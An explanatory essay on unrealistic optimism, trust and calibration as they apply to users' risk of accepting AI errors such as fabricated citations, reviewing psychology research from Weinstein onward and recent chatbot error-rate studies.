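# Unrealistic optimism about AI errors and the calibration of user trust

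## What optimism, trust and reliance mean for users of AI

Comparative optimism means rating one's own risk of a bad event, such as a heart attack or a car crash, as lower than a comparable person's. Psychologists call it unrealistic optimism when the facts about the person or group do not justify the lower rating. Neil Weinstein's surveys of American students made the subject well known in the early 1980s. People who use AI systems face a newer risk, which is getting answers that read well but are wrong. Users may believe that such errors mostly happen to other people, and this belief may lead them to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have checked. Each of these two claims needs its own evidence.

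A graduate student finishing a literature review might know that chatbots invent sources. She might have read about lawyers who cited non-existent cases in court, and she would tell a friend to be careful. But she might still ask a chatbot for a reference to support one of her sentences, then paste the author, title, journal and year it gives her into her document without looking them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks just as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check it.

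Fabricated references do reach print. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Hua and Barbre, 2026) reports 17 confirmed fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before. They appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers. People who write about teaching computing have probably heard that language models make up references, but a count of false references doesn't show what they believed about their own reference lists.

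The student's knowledge that chatbots make things up is a general belief about AI or its users. She can be completely convinced of it and still never form the personal belief that the reference in front of her may be false and that she may not notice.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Research on automation similarly distinguishes what people feel about a system from what they do with it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions researchers still use, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output or leaving a task to it. The review connects the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions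 lead to actions as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The student may distrust the chatbot but paste the reference anyway because her deadline is an hour away. A questionnaire could measure her trust, but researchers would have to examine her document to measure her reliance.

A person's general outlook is also not a reliable guide to how much they will trust in a particular case. In studies of trust between people, Lee and See found no reliable relationship between how much someone trusts in general and how much they trust a specific partner. They also describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to sort people by their general tendency towards complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. When the automation's reliability stayed constant,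 the people who scored high for this tendency caught 53.4% of its failures, and the others caught 18.7%. This result comes from one condition of one experiment, and its direction surprised researchers at the time, but it is a reason for caution about any study that infers how carefully people check AI from what they say they think of it.

### What has to be true if users see AI errors as other people's problem

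The full claim is that users think AI errors will mostly harm others, that they are mistaken in this, and that the mistake costs them something. It needs three conditions:

1. A self-other gap exists. This is the measured difference between the risk, benefit or skill that people assign to themselves and to others. Here, users would have to rate their own risk from AI errors as lower than that of comparable users.
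2. The gap is unwarranted. Users who rate their own risk as lower do not in fact face a lower risk.
3. The gap leads people to accept wrong answers. If they saw their own risk as they see other people's, they would accept fewer.

A user can think AI errors are less likely to harm her than other people without thinking the AI makes fewer errors for her. An error does harm only if the system makes it and the user misses it, so the risk is the product of two probabilities. Suppose a chatbot invents one reference in five, and a student, like everybody else, catches half of the inventions. On average, one in ten of the references she asks for will be false and escape her notice. If she knows how often the chatbot invents references but thinks she catches nine in ten of the inventions, she will estimate her own risk at one in fifty and other people's, correctly, at one in ten. This resembles what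 communication researchers call the third-person effect, the belief that messages or media influence other people more than oneself. A user who thinks a chatbot's confident tone misleads other readers but not her shows the same pattern.

Some users are right to rate their own risk lower than other people's. A librarian who looks up every reference, for example, runs a smaller risk than most users. A researcher would need to know how many errors get past her, and how many get past the people she compares herself with, to call her optimism unrealistic. A survey that collects only ratings does not provide those numbers.

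The causal condition requires still more evidence, since people also accept wrong answers for reasons unrelated to optimism about themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they held a favourable attitude towards AI. Effort and a general attitude towards AI could both have these effects even if nobody believed that errors happen to other people. To show that the self-other gap contributes, a study has to change the gap, or at least measure it, and then test whether people accept fewer wrong answers when the gap is smaller.

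Unrealistic optimism about AI errors, in which people expect fewer errors for themselves than for others, is easy to confuse with overestimating AI's accuracy for everybody. Someone who thinks that chatbots get one answer in a hundred wrong, when they get one in five wrong, will rely on them too much. But she may expect the same error rate for her neighbour, in which case she has no self-other gap. A researcher can test for a general overestimate by asking one question about accuracy and comparing the reply with the system's record. Testing for unrealistic optimism requires a rating for oneself, a rating for others and some evidence on whether the difference is justified. The remedies probably differ too. Publishing the error rate should help people who have it wrong, but it tells nothing new to those who already know the rate and apply it to everyone but themselves.

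### Why lower trust is not better calibration

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or confidence in a system and how often the system is right. Discrimination is the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, case by case. Lee and See use a related term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Users can overrely on a system by following it when it is wrong, or underrely on it by rejecting it when it is right. For overreliance, Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of underreliance is the paper mill, where some operators refused automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

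A small calculation shows how optimism, trust and reliance are related. An AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three people use it, and each of them either follows an answer or replaces it with their own. Their replacement for a wrong answer is right half of the time, and their replacement for a right answer is always wrong.

User A follows all 100 of an AI's answers. User B has become more sceptical after reading a warning about AI errors, and follows 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. User C also follows 80 answers, but more of them are right.

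| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Wrong answers repaired | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 2 | 66 |
| C | 76 | 4 | 8 | 84 |

The warning cut B's overreliance from 20 answers to 16, but it also led B to reject 16 right answers while correcting only 2 wrong ones. Assuming that B loses all 16 is harsh, but the result does not depend on it. If B worked out half of them unaided, B's score would be 74, still below that of the user who never questioned anything.

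All three users could correctly say that the AI is right about 80% of the time. They would then be perfectly calibrated, but their scores would still be 80, 66 and 84. B and C follow the same number of answers, but C scores higher because of better discrimination: C rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, while B rejects 20% of each. If the warning persuaded B that the AI is right only 60% of the time, B's trust would be lower but worse calibrated. A study that shows only that a warning reduced trust, or reduced reliance overall, therefore doesn't show whether the warning did any good.

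The arithmetic also gives a break-even point. Let *p* be the share of answers that the AI gets right, *h* the share of right answers that the user follows, *f* the share of wrong answers that the user follows, and *r* the chance of repairing a wrong answer after rejecting it. The user's expected share of correct final answers is

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *r*.

A user who follows every answer scores *p*. Being sceptical improves on that only if the user corrects more wrong answers than they reject right ones, so (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*r* must exceed *p*(1 − *h*). With the numbers above, a user must be more than eight times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. User C is sixteen times as likely. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate. For an AI that is right on 95 questions in 100, it is 38, and C's same skill would lower the score from 95 to about 92.

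This holds when the two kinds of mistake do equal harm. One false citation in a court filing may do more damage than leaving out a dozen good ones, so a lawyer might sensibly reject some correct answers, as B does, to avoid it. Even so, C does better than B, because C follows fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

Asking people whether their trust in an AI system is well placed cannot replace checking their answers against the system's performance. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom rated a system of their own choice. Users who trusted their system more were also more confident that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and users with more of this confidence reported relying on the system more (0.60). Rehman states that he measured perceived calibration,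 which may differ from actual calibration, and he had no record of how often the systems were right. These coefficients could therefore have come from users who judge their systems well or from users who only think they do.

### How often current systems err

The figure of 80 in 100 is illustrative, and actual error rates in 2026 depend heavily on the task. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February that fabricated information and many other failures had generally become less likely, but that systems still commonly made mistakes on more complex tasks and that no combination of methods eliminated errors.

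The best models now rarely make mistakes on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models from leading providers 544 short tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat of a task and every close variant of it. Most of the wrong answers (73%) came from visual perception. These are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. The drop from single to repeated success still matters for users, because a person who relaxes after seeing a chatbot succeed once hasn't tested whether it will succeed on repeats or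 close variants of the task.

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a similar unevenness on questions closer to daily life. The British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the replies to 22 of them, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate and reliable, but others presented outdated information as current or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot was plainly inconsistent. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reported a much worse headline result for the trade outlet InvestmentNews: major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. That rate depends as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the models, so it should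 not be taken as the error rate for a saver asking how a pension works.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the student with her literature review. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. Among the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that does not exist, and 31.8% were correct in every field they checked. The remaining third were refusals and real papers with some detail wrong. Often the title and first author were right but the model had invented the co-authors, whom a hurried reader would not check. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 52.1% of the requests, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

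The test was hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated. The newest model tested dated from May 2026, and a chatbot that can search the web may do better. But search had not eliminated the problem in the commercial legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues examined in 2025, for which *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* gives fabrication rates of 17% to 33%. So a user may face an error rate of a few per cent on one request and a third on the next. Lee and See call trust that follows such differences between functions "functional specificity". The belief that chatbots often make things up doesn't distinguish between functions, so it gives the student no reason to check a supplied reference more carefully than the answer to an easy question.

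## Surveys of health and driving risks, and whether they show a bias

Psychologists have been asking people to compare their own risks with other people's since the late 1970s. Most of these surveys cover illness, accidents or crime, and they usually find a gap between how people rate their own risk and how they rate others'. It is much harder to tell whether the gap reflects a bias. Since 2011, a group of critics has argued that the usual survey question can produce a gap even when every respondent answers correctly. The same objection applies to surveys that ask AI users that question.

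### The founding surveys

In his first study, published in 1980, Weinstein asked 258 American college students how their chances of 42 future events compared with their classmates'. Some events were good, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were bad, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. On average, the students rated their own chances as higher for the good events and lower for the bad ones.

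College students are likely to be healthier and to come from wealthier homes than most people their age. Weinstein (1987), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems*, therefore took a random sample from the telephone directory of New Brunswick, New Jersey. The 296 participants were between 18 and 65, and each rated 10 or 11 of 32 hazards. For each hazard, they compared their future risk with that of men or women their own age, choosing one of seven answers from "much below average" to "much above average", which Weinstein scored from −3 to +3. He reasoned that the mean should be zero in an unbiased group, because people with an above-average risk would balance those below it.

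| Hazard | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Drug addiction | −2.17 |
| Drinking problem | −2.02 |
| Food poisoning | −1.25 |
| Lung cancer | −0.77 |
| Tooth decay | −0.58 |
| Serious injury in a car | −0.27 |
| Heart attack | −0.24 |
| High blood pressure | −0.02 |
| Cancer of any kind | +0.08 |

For 25 of the 32 hazards, the mean was further below zero than chance would explain. The last three in the table are among the seven exceptions. Sex and education made no reliable difference to any of the ratings, and age was related to only three of them, so the gap was not limited to young people or students.

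In the best-known study of driving, Svenson (1981) asked 81 Americans and 80 Swedes to rank themselves among the other participants by either safety or skill. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the better half for safety and 93% for skill; among the Swedes, 77% did so for safety and 69% for skill. Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated the study with 1,203 American drivers, who compared themselves with other drivers in their state. On a scale close to Svenson's, over 90% placed themselves in the better half for both safety and skill. On a second version of the scale, which had a separate option for exactly average, 14.6% of respondents chose that option for skill, and the share who rated their skill above average fell to 78%.

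These drivers were judging a present ability, whereas Weinstein's respondents were judging future events. Psychologists call the tendency to rate one's own abilities above average the better-than-average effect. Both kinds of judgement matter for AI errors, because a user's risk of being misled depends partly on their skill at catching errors.

### Asking one question or two

Weinstein used the direct method, in which people give a single rating of themselves compared with others. With the indirect method, people rate their own risk and the average person's risk separately, and the researcher subtracts one from the other. A student might mark −2 on the direct question. On the indirect questions, she might put her own risk at 10% and the average student's at 25%, a gap of 15 percentage points.

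The direct question is shorter and probably easier for people who are not used to numerical scales. But it combines beliefs about one's own risk and other people's risk in one number, as Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001) point out in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?* Suppose a student reads a warning about AI errors and her rating moves from −2 to −1. She may have raised her estimate of her own risk, or decided that other users are more careful than she had thought. Only the first change gives her a clear reason to check the next answer.

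Experiments on mood show that this difficulty is real. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd reanalysed two experiments in which students rated their own risk and the typical student's after researchers had put them in a happy, sad or neutral mood. Happy students rated the typical student's risk higher than students in a neutral mood did, but rated their own about the same. Sad students rated their own risk higher, although the difference was not quite statistically significant in the smaller experiment. A direct question would have shown only that the gap was wider in a happy mood, and a reader might have concluded that happiness makes people feel safe.

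The size of the gap also depends on how the question is asked. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite evidence that gaps tend to be larger with the direct method than with the indirect method, and larger on scales with few options than on scales with many, though they also cite a study with conflicting results. Researchers can also use the indirect method to study skill. In *Comparative Perceptions of Driver Ability*, 178 drivers rated themselves, an average driver and a very good driver on the same eight scales, such as "dangerous" to "safe". Up to 80% rated themselves above the average driver.

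### What makes the gap wider

People report a wider gap when they think they can control the outcome. In Weinstein's New Jersey survey, the hazards that respondents considered most preventable tended to have the lowest ratings (a correlation of −0.45 across the 32 hazards). *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, a survey of about 8,700 people during the COVID-19 pandemic, asked about catching the disease and becoming seriously ill from it. Respondents thought they had much more control over whether they caught it than over how ill they became. Their self-other gap was 0.80 standard deviations for infection and 0.35 for severity, and the difference in perceived control accounted for part of the difference between the gaps.

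Weinstein's respondents were also less optimistic about hazards that had struck them or people they knew. He could not separate the effect of experience from that of frequency, because people had more experience of common problems (the correlation between the two was 0.90). Both predicted the gap far less well than the belief that a problem which hasn't appeared by a person's present age is unlikely to appear later, which had a correlation of −0.82 with the ratings. On average, respondents did no more than "agree somewhat" with this for any hazard, so even a weak form of the belief went with a wide gap. These are correlations across hazards, however, and Weinstein concluded that finding the causes would take experiments.

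A chatbot user could easily reason in the same way. If she has never noticed an invented reference, she may conclude that she doesn't get them. But this is weaker evidence than never having had a gallstone, because an invented reference looks like a real one, while a gallstone attack is hard to miss.

Measured optimism also depends on whom respondents compare themselves with. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* notes that people show less optimism when they have little control over the event, have experienced it before, expect feedback soon, or compare themselves with someone close to them rather than someone distant. Respondents asked about a vague "average person" can imagine somebody unusually careless. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concluded that changing the comparison person mostly changes the estimate for that person, so a survey that named a close friend could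 narrow the gap without much change in how respondents rate their own risk.

Weinstein found no relation between the seriousness of a hazard and people's optimism about it (a correlation of 0.01), and the gap was smaller for hazards that people worry about more. If people played down their own risk to avoid anxiety, the gap should be widest for the most serious hazards.

The gap can also last through months of bad news. Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal aspects of unrealistic optimism and robustness of this bias*, had 120 people repeatedly estimate their own and their peers' risk of COVID-19 infection over 12 months. They rated their own risk as lower during almost the entire study, and the pattern never reversed. The gap grew when government restrictions tightened, but neither the daily numbers of cases and deaths nor people's movements in the community predicted changes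 in its size. The researchers weren't trying to shrink the gap, as some health campaigns have, but their results suggest that news of a growing danger doesn't shrink it by itself.

### How correct answers can look optimistic

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, raised a statistical objection by showing that unbiased people can produce the pattern that Weinstein found.

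Suppose an event will happen to 5% of people. Each person has a clue about whether it will happen to them, such as a family history or a medical test, and the clue is right 80% of the time. Among 1,000 people, this gives the following numbers.

| | Will be affected | Will not be affected | Total | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clue points to harm | 40 | 190 | 230 | 17.4% |
| Clue points to safety | 10 | 760 | 770 | 1.3% |
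| Everyone | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5.0% |

Everyone who uses the clue properly will put their own risk at either 1.3% or 17.4%. The mean of these estimates is 0.77 × 1.3% + 0.23 × 17.4%, or 5%, which is right. Yet 77% of the group will correctly say that their risk is below average.

Weinstein's argument was about the mean rating, not the share of people below average, so the objection needs another step. The mean can be zero only if the few people at high risk can give ratings far enough above zero to balance everyone else's. In the example, if the 770 people at low risk mark −1, the other 230 would have to mark about +3.3, but the scale stops at +3. The high-risk group may not even mark +3. The low-risk group faces about a quarter of the average risk and the high-risk group about three and a half times the average, so people who think in ratios might see the two groups as equally far from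 average and mark −2 and +2. The mean would then be −1.08, and only nine of the 32 hazards in Weinstein's survey had a lower one.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the limits of the scale by imagining people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in the United Kingdom get lung cancer. If those 6% mark +3 and the other 94% cautiously mark −1, the mean is −0.76. Weinstein's respondents had a mean of −0.77 for lung cancer. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a mean of this size can arise without bias.

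A survey may also include too few of the people who will experience the event. If an event affects 5% of people, a random sample of 100 will include five of them on average, but it has a 44% chance of including fewer and a 38% chance of including more. Of samples of 25, 64% include too small a share of these people. The ratings in a typical small survey will therefore lean towards optimism. This problem is less serious than the limits of the scale, because the errors cancel out over many surveys and are smaller in large samples.

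The indirect method avoids the limits of the scale if people can answer in percentages. Respondents in the example would write either 1.3% or 17.4% for themselves and 5% for the average person, and the mean gap would be zero. But this works only if they know the average. Harris and colleagues point out that imperfect estimates of rare events tend to be too high, since there is more room for error above a small number than below it. If everybody in the example believed that the event affects 20% of people, someone with a reassuring clue would estimate their own risk at 5.9%, and someone with a worrying clue at 50%. The mean estimate would be 16% for oneself and 20% for others. A researcher might call this gap of four percentage points optimism, even though on average these people think they are three times as likely to be affected as they really are.

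*Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* (2013) argues that most drivers can be safer than average because accidents are unevenly spread. If one driver in ten causes all the accidents, the other nine are safer than average. Svenson avoided this problem by asking drivers to rank themselves, since only half of all drivers can be in the safer half. Even so, more than half can have good reason to think they are in it. Suppose every driver in the safer half has a clean record, and so do 60% of the rest. Then 80% of drivers have a clean record, and each of them has a 62.5% chance of being in the safer half.

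This defence has a limit. If people claim only a rank that they have at least an even chance of holding, at most 40% can correctly claim to be in the safest fifth, because at least half of those who claim it must belong there. In Koppel and colleagues' results, 46.5% put themselves in the safest fifth on one scale and 42.7% on the other. For skill, the figures were 34.5% and 26.5%, within the limit. If these online volunteers drive about as safely as other people in their states, the safety ratings therefore show some sign of a real error, but a much smaller one than one might infer from the headline figure of over 90%.

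### Common events reverse the pattern

The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for an event that happens to 95% of people. With a clue that is right 80% of the time, 77% of people would correctly put their own risk at 98.7%, and the other 23% would put theirs at 82.6%. Most people would then truthfully answer "above average", and a researcher using Weinstein's method would think they were pessimists.

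Real respondents behave this way. *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* found that people were optimistic about rare bad events and common good ones, but pessimistic about common bad events and rare good ones. Its explanation, which Chambers, Windschitl and Suls (2003) also proposed in *Egocentrism, Event Frequency, and Comparative Optimism*, is that people asked to compare themselves with others think mostly about themselves. Someone asked whether she is more or less likely than the average student to get a rare disease thinks "I probably won't get it" and marks a low number, without considering that the average student probably won't get it either. On this account she makes a mistake, but wanting the future to be good doesn't cause it. In Harris and Hahn's account, respondents make no mistake. Both accounts predict the same pattern of ratings, so the pattern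 alone cannot show which is right.

Getting a wrong answer is common among people who use AI regularly. If a chatbot is wrong 3% of the time, someone who asks it 100 unrelated questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A survey could ask people whether they are more or less likely than other users to get a wrong answer this year. Accurate respondents who know something relevant about themselves, such as how often they use a chatbot, will lean towards "more likely". If users lean towards "less likely" instead, the statistical artefact cannot be the reason, and the result would be better evidence of optimism than most of the findings on illness. A mean of zero would be harder to interpret, because real optimism and the artefact might have cancelled each other out.

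Small changes in the question would alter this. Few users will be fined by a court for citing a case that an AI invented, so accurate answers about that risk would look optimistic. Asking people how many wrong answers they receive could also produce apparent optimism. If a few heavy users ask most of the questions, most people would truthfully report fewer errors than average.

### Looking for optimism after removing the artefacts

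A study can separate real optimism from the artefact only if it includes events for which the two explanations predict different answers. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about rare bad events and common good ones, where both explanations make the same prediction.

| Kind of event | Example | Real optimists would rate their own chance as | The artefact makes the mean rating look |
|---|---|---|---|
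| Rare and bad | Lung cancer | Lower | Lower |
| Common and bad | A wrong answer from a chatbot | Lower | Higher |
| Rare and good | Becoming wealthy | Higher | Lower |
| Common and good | Owning a home | Higher | Higher |

Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for the artefacts. In the first, the same people gave comparative ratings of events and also judged how frequent, desirable and controllable each one was. This let the researchers use regression to test whether desirability still made a difference after controlling for frequency. They found no remaining optimism in any of the five studies. In the third and fourth, participants overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, the opposite of wishful thinking.

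These results also change the meaning of the finding on control. If people can reduce a risk through their own actions, those who take precautions know that they differ from the average person. Non-smokers are right to say that they are less likely than average to get lung cancer, because the average includes smokers. Accurate respondents, not only biased ones, would therefore produce a wider gap for controllable hazards.

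Harris and colleagues concluded that earlier results from the comparative method provide no evidence for optimism. People might still misjudge their own risks, but detecting this would require a measure that does not depend on the mean of many comparative ratings.

### Comparing estimates with known risks

*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), which Weinstein co-wrote, replied to the 2011 objection by distinguishing several kinds of optimism. It argued that the criticism mainly affects studies that infer a bias from a whole group's comparative ratings, and is less serious than it seems even for those. Researchers can instead compare each person's estimate with a known risk, or check whether people with a strong risk factor recognise that it applies to them.

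Weinstein's New Jersey survey already contained some evidence of this kind. Of the respondents who never drank alcohol, 77% gave themselves the lowest possible rating for a future drinking problem. Of those who drank at least four times a week, only 18% rated their risk as above average. The artefact cannot easily explain this, because frequent drinkers had reason to think their risk was high, yet most did not rate it that way. How often people wore a seat belt was also unrelated to how they rated their risk of serious injury in a car. But smokers gave clearly higher ratings for lung cancer (a correlation of 0.56), and so did people with diabetes in the family for diabetes (0.65). People seem to have accepted a risk that came from their relatives more easily than one that came from their own habits, although smoking is an important exception.

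Whether smokers seem optimistic about their risk can depend on what researchers compare their estimates with. In *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking*, current and former smokers estimated how many of 1,000 smokers would get lung cancer. Their mean answer was about 480, while the study counted 30 as correct, and 99.5% of respondents guessed too high. The question was about smokers in general, so a smoker who thinks that half of all smokers get lung cancer might still put her own chance at 20%. She would then be optimistic compared with other smokers but far too pessimistic about herself by the study's standard. A campaign that gave her the correct figure might reduce her fear of smoking.

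Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found a similar pattern in the few earlier studies that had compared estimates with actual risks. The self-other gap seemed to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. If the same is true of AI errors, a user could have a large gap and still estimate fairly accurately how many errors will get past her.

In *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease*, Gassen, Nowak and colleagues (2021) used medical information as the outside standard, calculating a clinical risk score for 492 people in a Texas county from factors such as existing illnesses. Those with higher scores accepted that they would be more likely to become severely ill if infected, but thought they were less likely to catch the virus. This held after the researchers controlled for possible exposure at work, household size and other influences on infection.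 Greater caution does not seem to explain the result, because these people generally behaved much like everyone else while the county was under orders to stay at home, and they had travelled more recently within Texas. The evidence is only suggestive, because the clinical score measured the danger of severe disease, while these people were optimistic about infection.

Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) addressed several weaknesses of the usual survey in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. In November 2001 they questioned a national random sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, over the internet. Respondents estimated the percentage chance, first for themselves and then for the average American, of eight events in the next 12 months, such as being hurt in a terror attack, being the victim of another violent crime or getting the flu. If people judge both risks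 correctly, the personal estimates in a random national sample should average the same as the estimates for the average American, but the personal estimates were lower.

Overestimation of rare events is a better explanation than under-sampling or a short scale, since the sample was large and the scale ran from 0% to 100%. People who lived more than 100 miles from the World Trade Center estimated their own chance of being hurt in a terror attack at 19.7% on average, compared with 30.6% among those who lived closer. No major attack took place in the United States in the following year. About 44% of the people living nearby answered exactly 50%, which Fischhoff and colleagues think often means "I don't know". If respondents also gave inflated figures for the average American, a gap could appear without any wish to feel safe, as in the example where everyone believed that 20% of people would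 be affected. The survey also began by making respondents angry, afraid or sad about the attacks. The survey is good evidence that comparative optimism exists in a representative population, but weaker evidence that the optimism is an error.

### How people revise their estimates after good and bad news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan introduced a different method in 2011, which does not require people to compare themselves with others. *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events* (Marks and Baines, 2017) describes this belief-update task. A participant estimates her own chance of a bad event, sees how often it happens to people like her, and then estimates her chance again. A figure of 30% is good news if she first said 40%, and a figure of 20% is bad news if she first said 10%. Several studies found that healthy people changed their estimates more after good news than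 after bad. Sharot and colleagues also scanned participants' brains and found that in more optimistic people, activity in one region of the frontal lobe tracked unexpectedly bad news less closely. They proposed that this uneven learning explains how people remain unrealistically optimistic despite information that contradicts their beliefs.

Shah, Harris and other critics argued that the task has statistical flaws of its own, one of which is that it can misclassify good news as bad. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of a disease is 30% but has evidence that her own odds of getting it are a quarter of the average person's. She correctly works out her own risk as about 10%. She then learns that the average is really 20%. The task classes this as bad news, because 20% is higher than her estimate of her own risk. But the disease is rarer than she had thought, so she should lower that estimate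 to about 6%. A researcher who expected it to rise would think she was ignoring a warning. Garrett and Sharot answered that such cases are rare. In two studies, participants estimated the average risk as well as their own, and the bias remained after the researchers classified the news correctly.

The critics also tried the task with positive events. An optimist should readily raise her estimate when she learns that a good event is more common than she thought, and be slow to lower it when she learns that the event is less common. A flaw in the task would produce the opposite result, just as the survey pattern for common and rare events reverses when the events are positive. In 2016 Shah and colleagues found that people changed their estimates for positive events more after bad news, which is the result a flaw would produce.

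Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that this comparison was unfair because good and bad news had not been equally far from participants' estimates. People generally change their estimates more when the new figure is further from their own. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, bad news about positive events differed from participants' estimates by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and good news by only 7.3. For negative events, the good news was further away (12.1 points against 8.3). Garrett and Sharot then ran an experiment on events that might happen within four weeks. They took the average frequencies from a survey and chose events whose frequencies centred on 50%, so that neither good nor bad news would be systematically further from participants' estimates. Participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, for both positive and negative events.

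Marks and Baines reused the critics' design but tried to remove the imbalance. Their 51 participants judged 20 positive and 20 negative events from Shah and colleagues' set, then saw averages 3 to 25 percentage points above or below their first estimates. Optimistic updating still appeared when the task included positive events. This counts against the claim that positive events always reverse the pattern, but the sample was small and the averages were invented. An invented average gives no correct answer to move towards for a participant whose true risk differs from the average for good reasons. The experiment can therefore show that people responded unevenly, but not how far either response was from the right one.

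## Experiments that try to change people's view of their own risk

In the belief-update task, participants learned about a risk from a number on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people mostly hear about dangers from the news, from campaigns and from what happens to people they know. Experiments with such messages have often changed how people rate risks. But in some, participants changed their rating of other people's risk more than their rating of their own, and few of the experiments recorded what participants did afterwards.

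### News reports and the impersonal impact hypothesis

In 1984 the psychologists Tyler and Cook tried to explain why media reports changed people's judgements of risk in some studies but not in others. They proposed that it depends on whether a study measured how common or important people think a problem is in society, or how likely they think it is to happen to them. According to their "impersonal impact" hypothesis, media reports mainly change judgements about society and have little effect on personal ones. Their three studies, with 465 students, supported this.

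This may be why the student with the literature review can know about the lawyers who cited invented cases and still not doubt her own references. Her confidence may be reasonable, because she learns from a story about lawyers how often something happens in another line of work, perhaps with another tool, but very little about her own references. Tyler and Cook accepted that their hypothesis would not always hold. It would probably fail when a report does contain information about the reader, for example by describing someone in her position doing what she does every day.

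The effect of the news on judgements about society may be smaller than psychologists used to think. A 1978 study found that people misjudge how often dramatic causes of death occur. According to the Technische Universität München, Pachur reanalysed that study along with two more recent ones and found that whether people over- or underestimated a cause of death did not depend on how dramatic it was.

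### When the gap closes because other people seem safer

*Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* (Dolinski, Kulesza and colleagues, 2021) reports three online experiments with 1,831 Polish participants, run in the autumn of 2020, before COVID-19 vaccines were available. Participants read a mock newspaper article or watched a video in which people either followed or ignored the rules against infection. On a scale from 1 to 11, they then rated their own chance of infection and that of a friend of the same age and gender. Control groups saw no article or video. The first two experiments gave these means.

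| Material | Own risk | Friend's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no article | 5.65 | 6.22 | 0.57 |
| Article, people follow the rules | 5.99 | 6.08 | 0.09 |
| Article, people ignore the rules | 5.44 | 6.21 | 0.77 |
| Experiment 2: no video | 6.43 | 7.14 | 0.71 |
| Video, people follow the rules | 5.18 | 5.91 | 0.73 |
| Video, people ignore the rules | 6.09 | 6.16 | 0.07 |

The gap almost vanished both after an article about careful people and after a video about careless people. Dolinski and colleagues suggest that reading takes more thought, so readers of the article compared themselves with the careful people and concluded that they were no better. They suggest that the video made viewers feel that careless people could infect them. The third experiment confirmed that the medium made a difference, but the gap also disappeared after an article about careless wedding guests,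 which this explanation had not predicted. *Exposing People to Others Not Following Recommendations Reduces Unrealistic Optimism* (Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues, 2023) also found a smaller gap after people saw others ignoring the rules.

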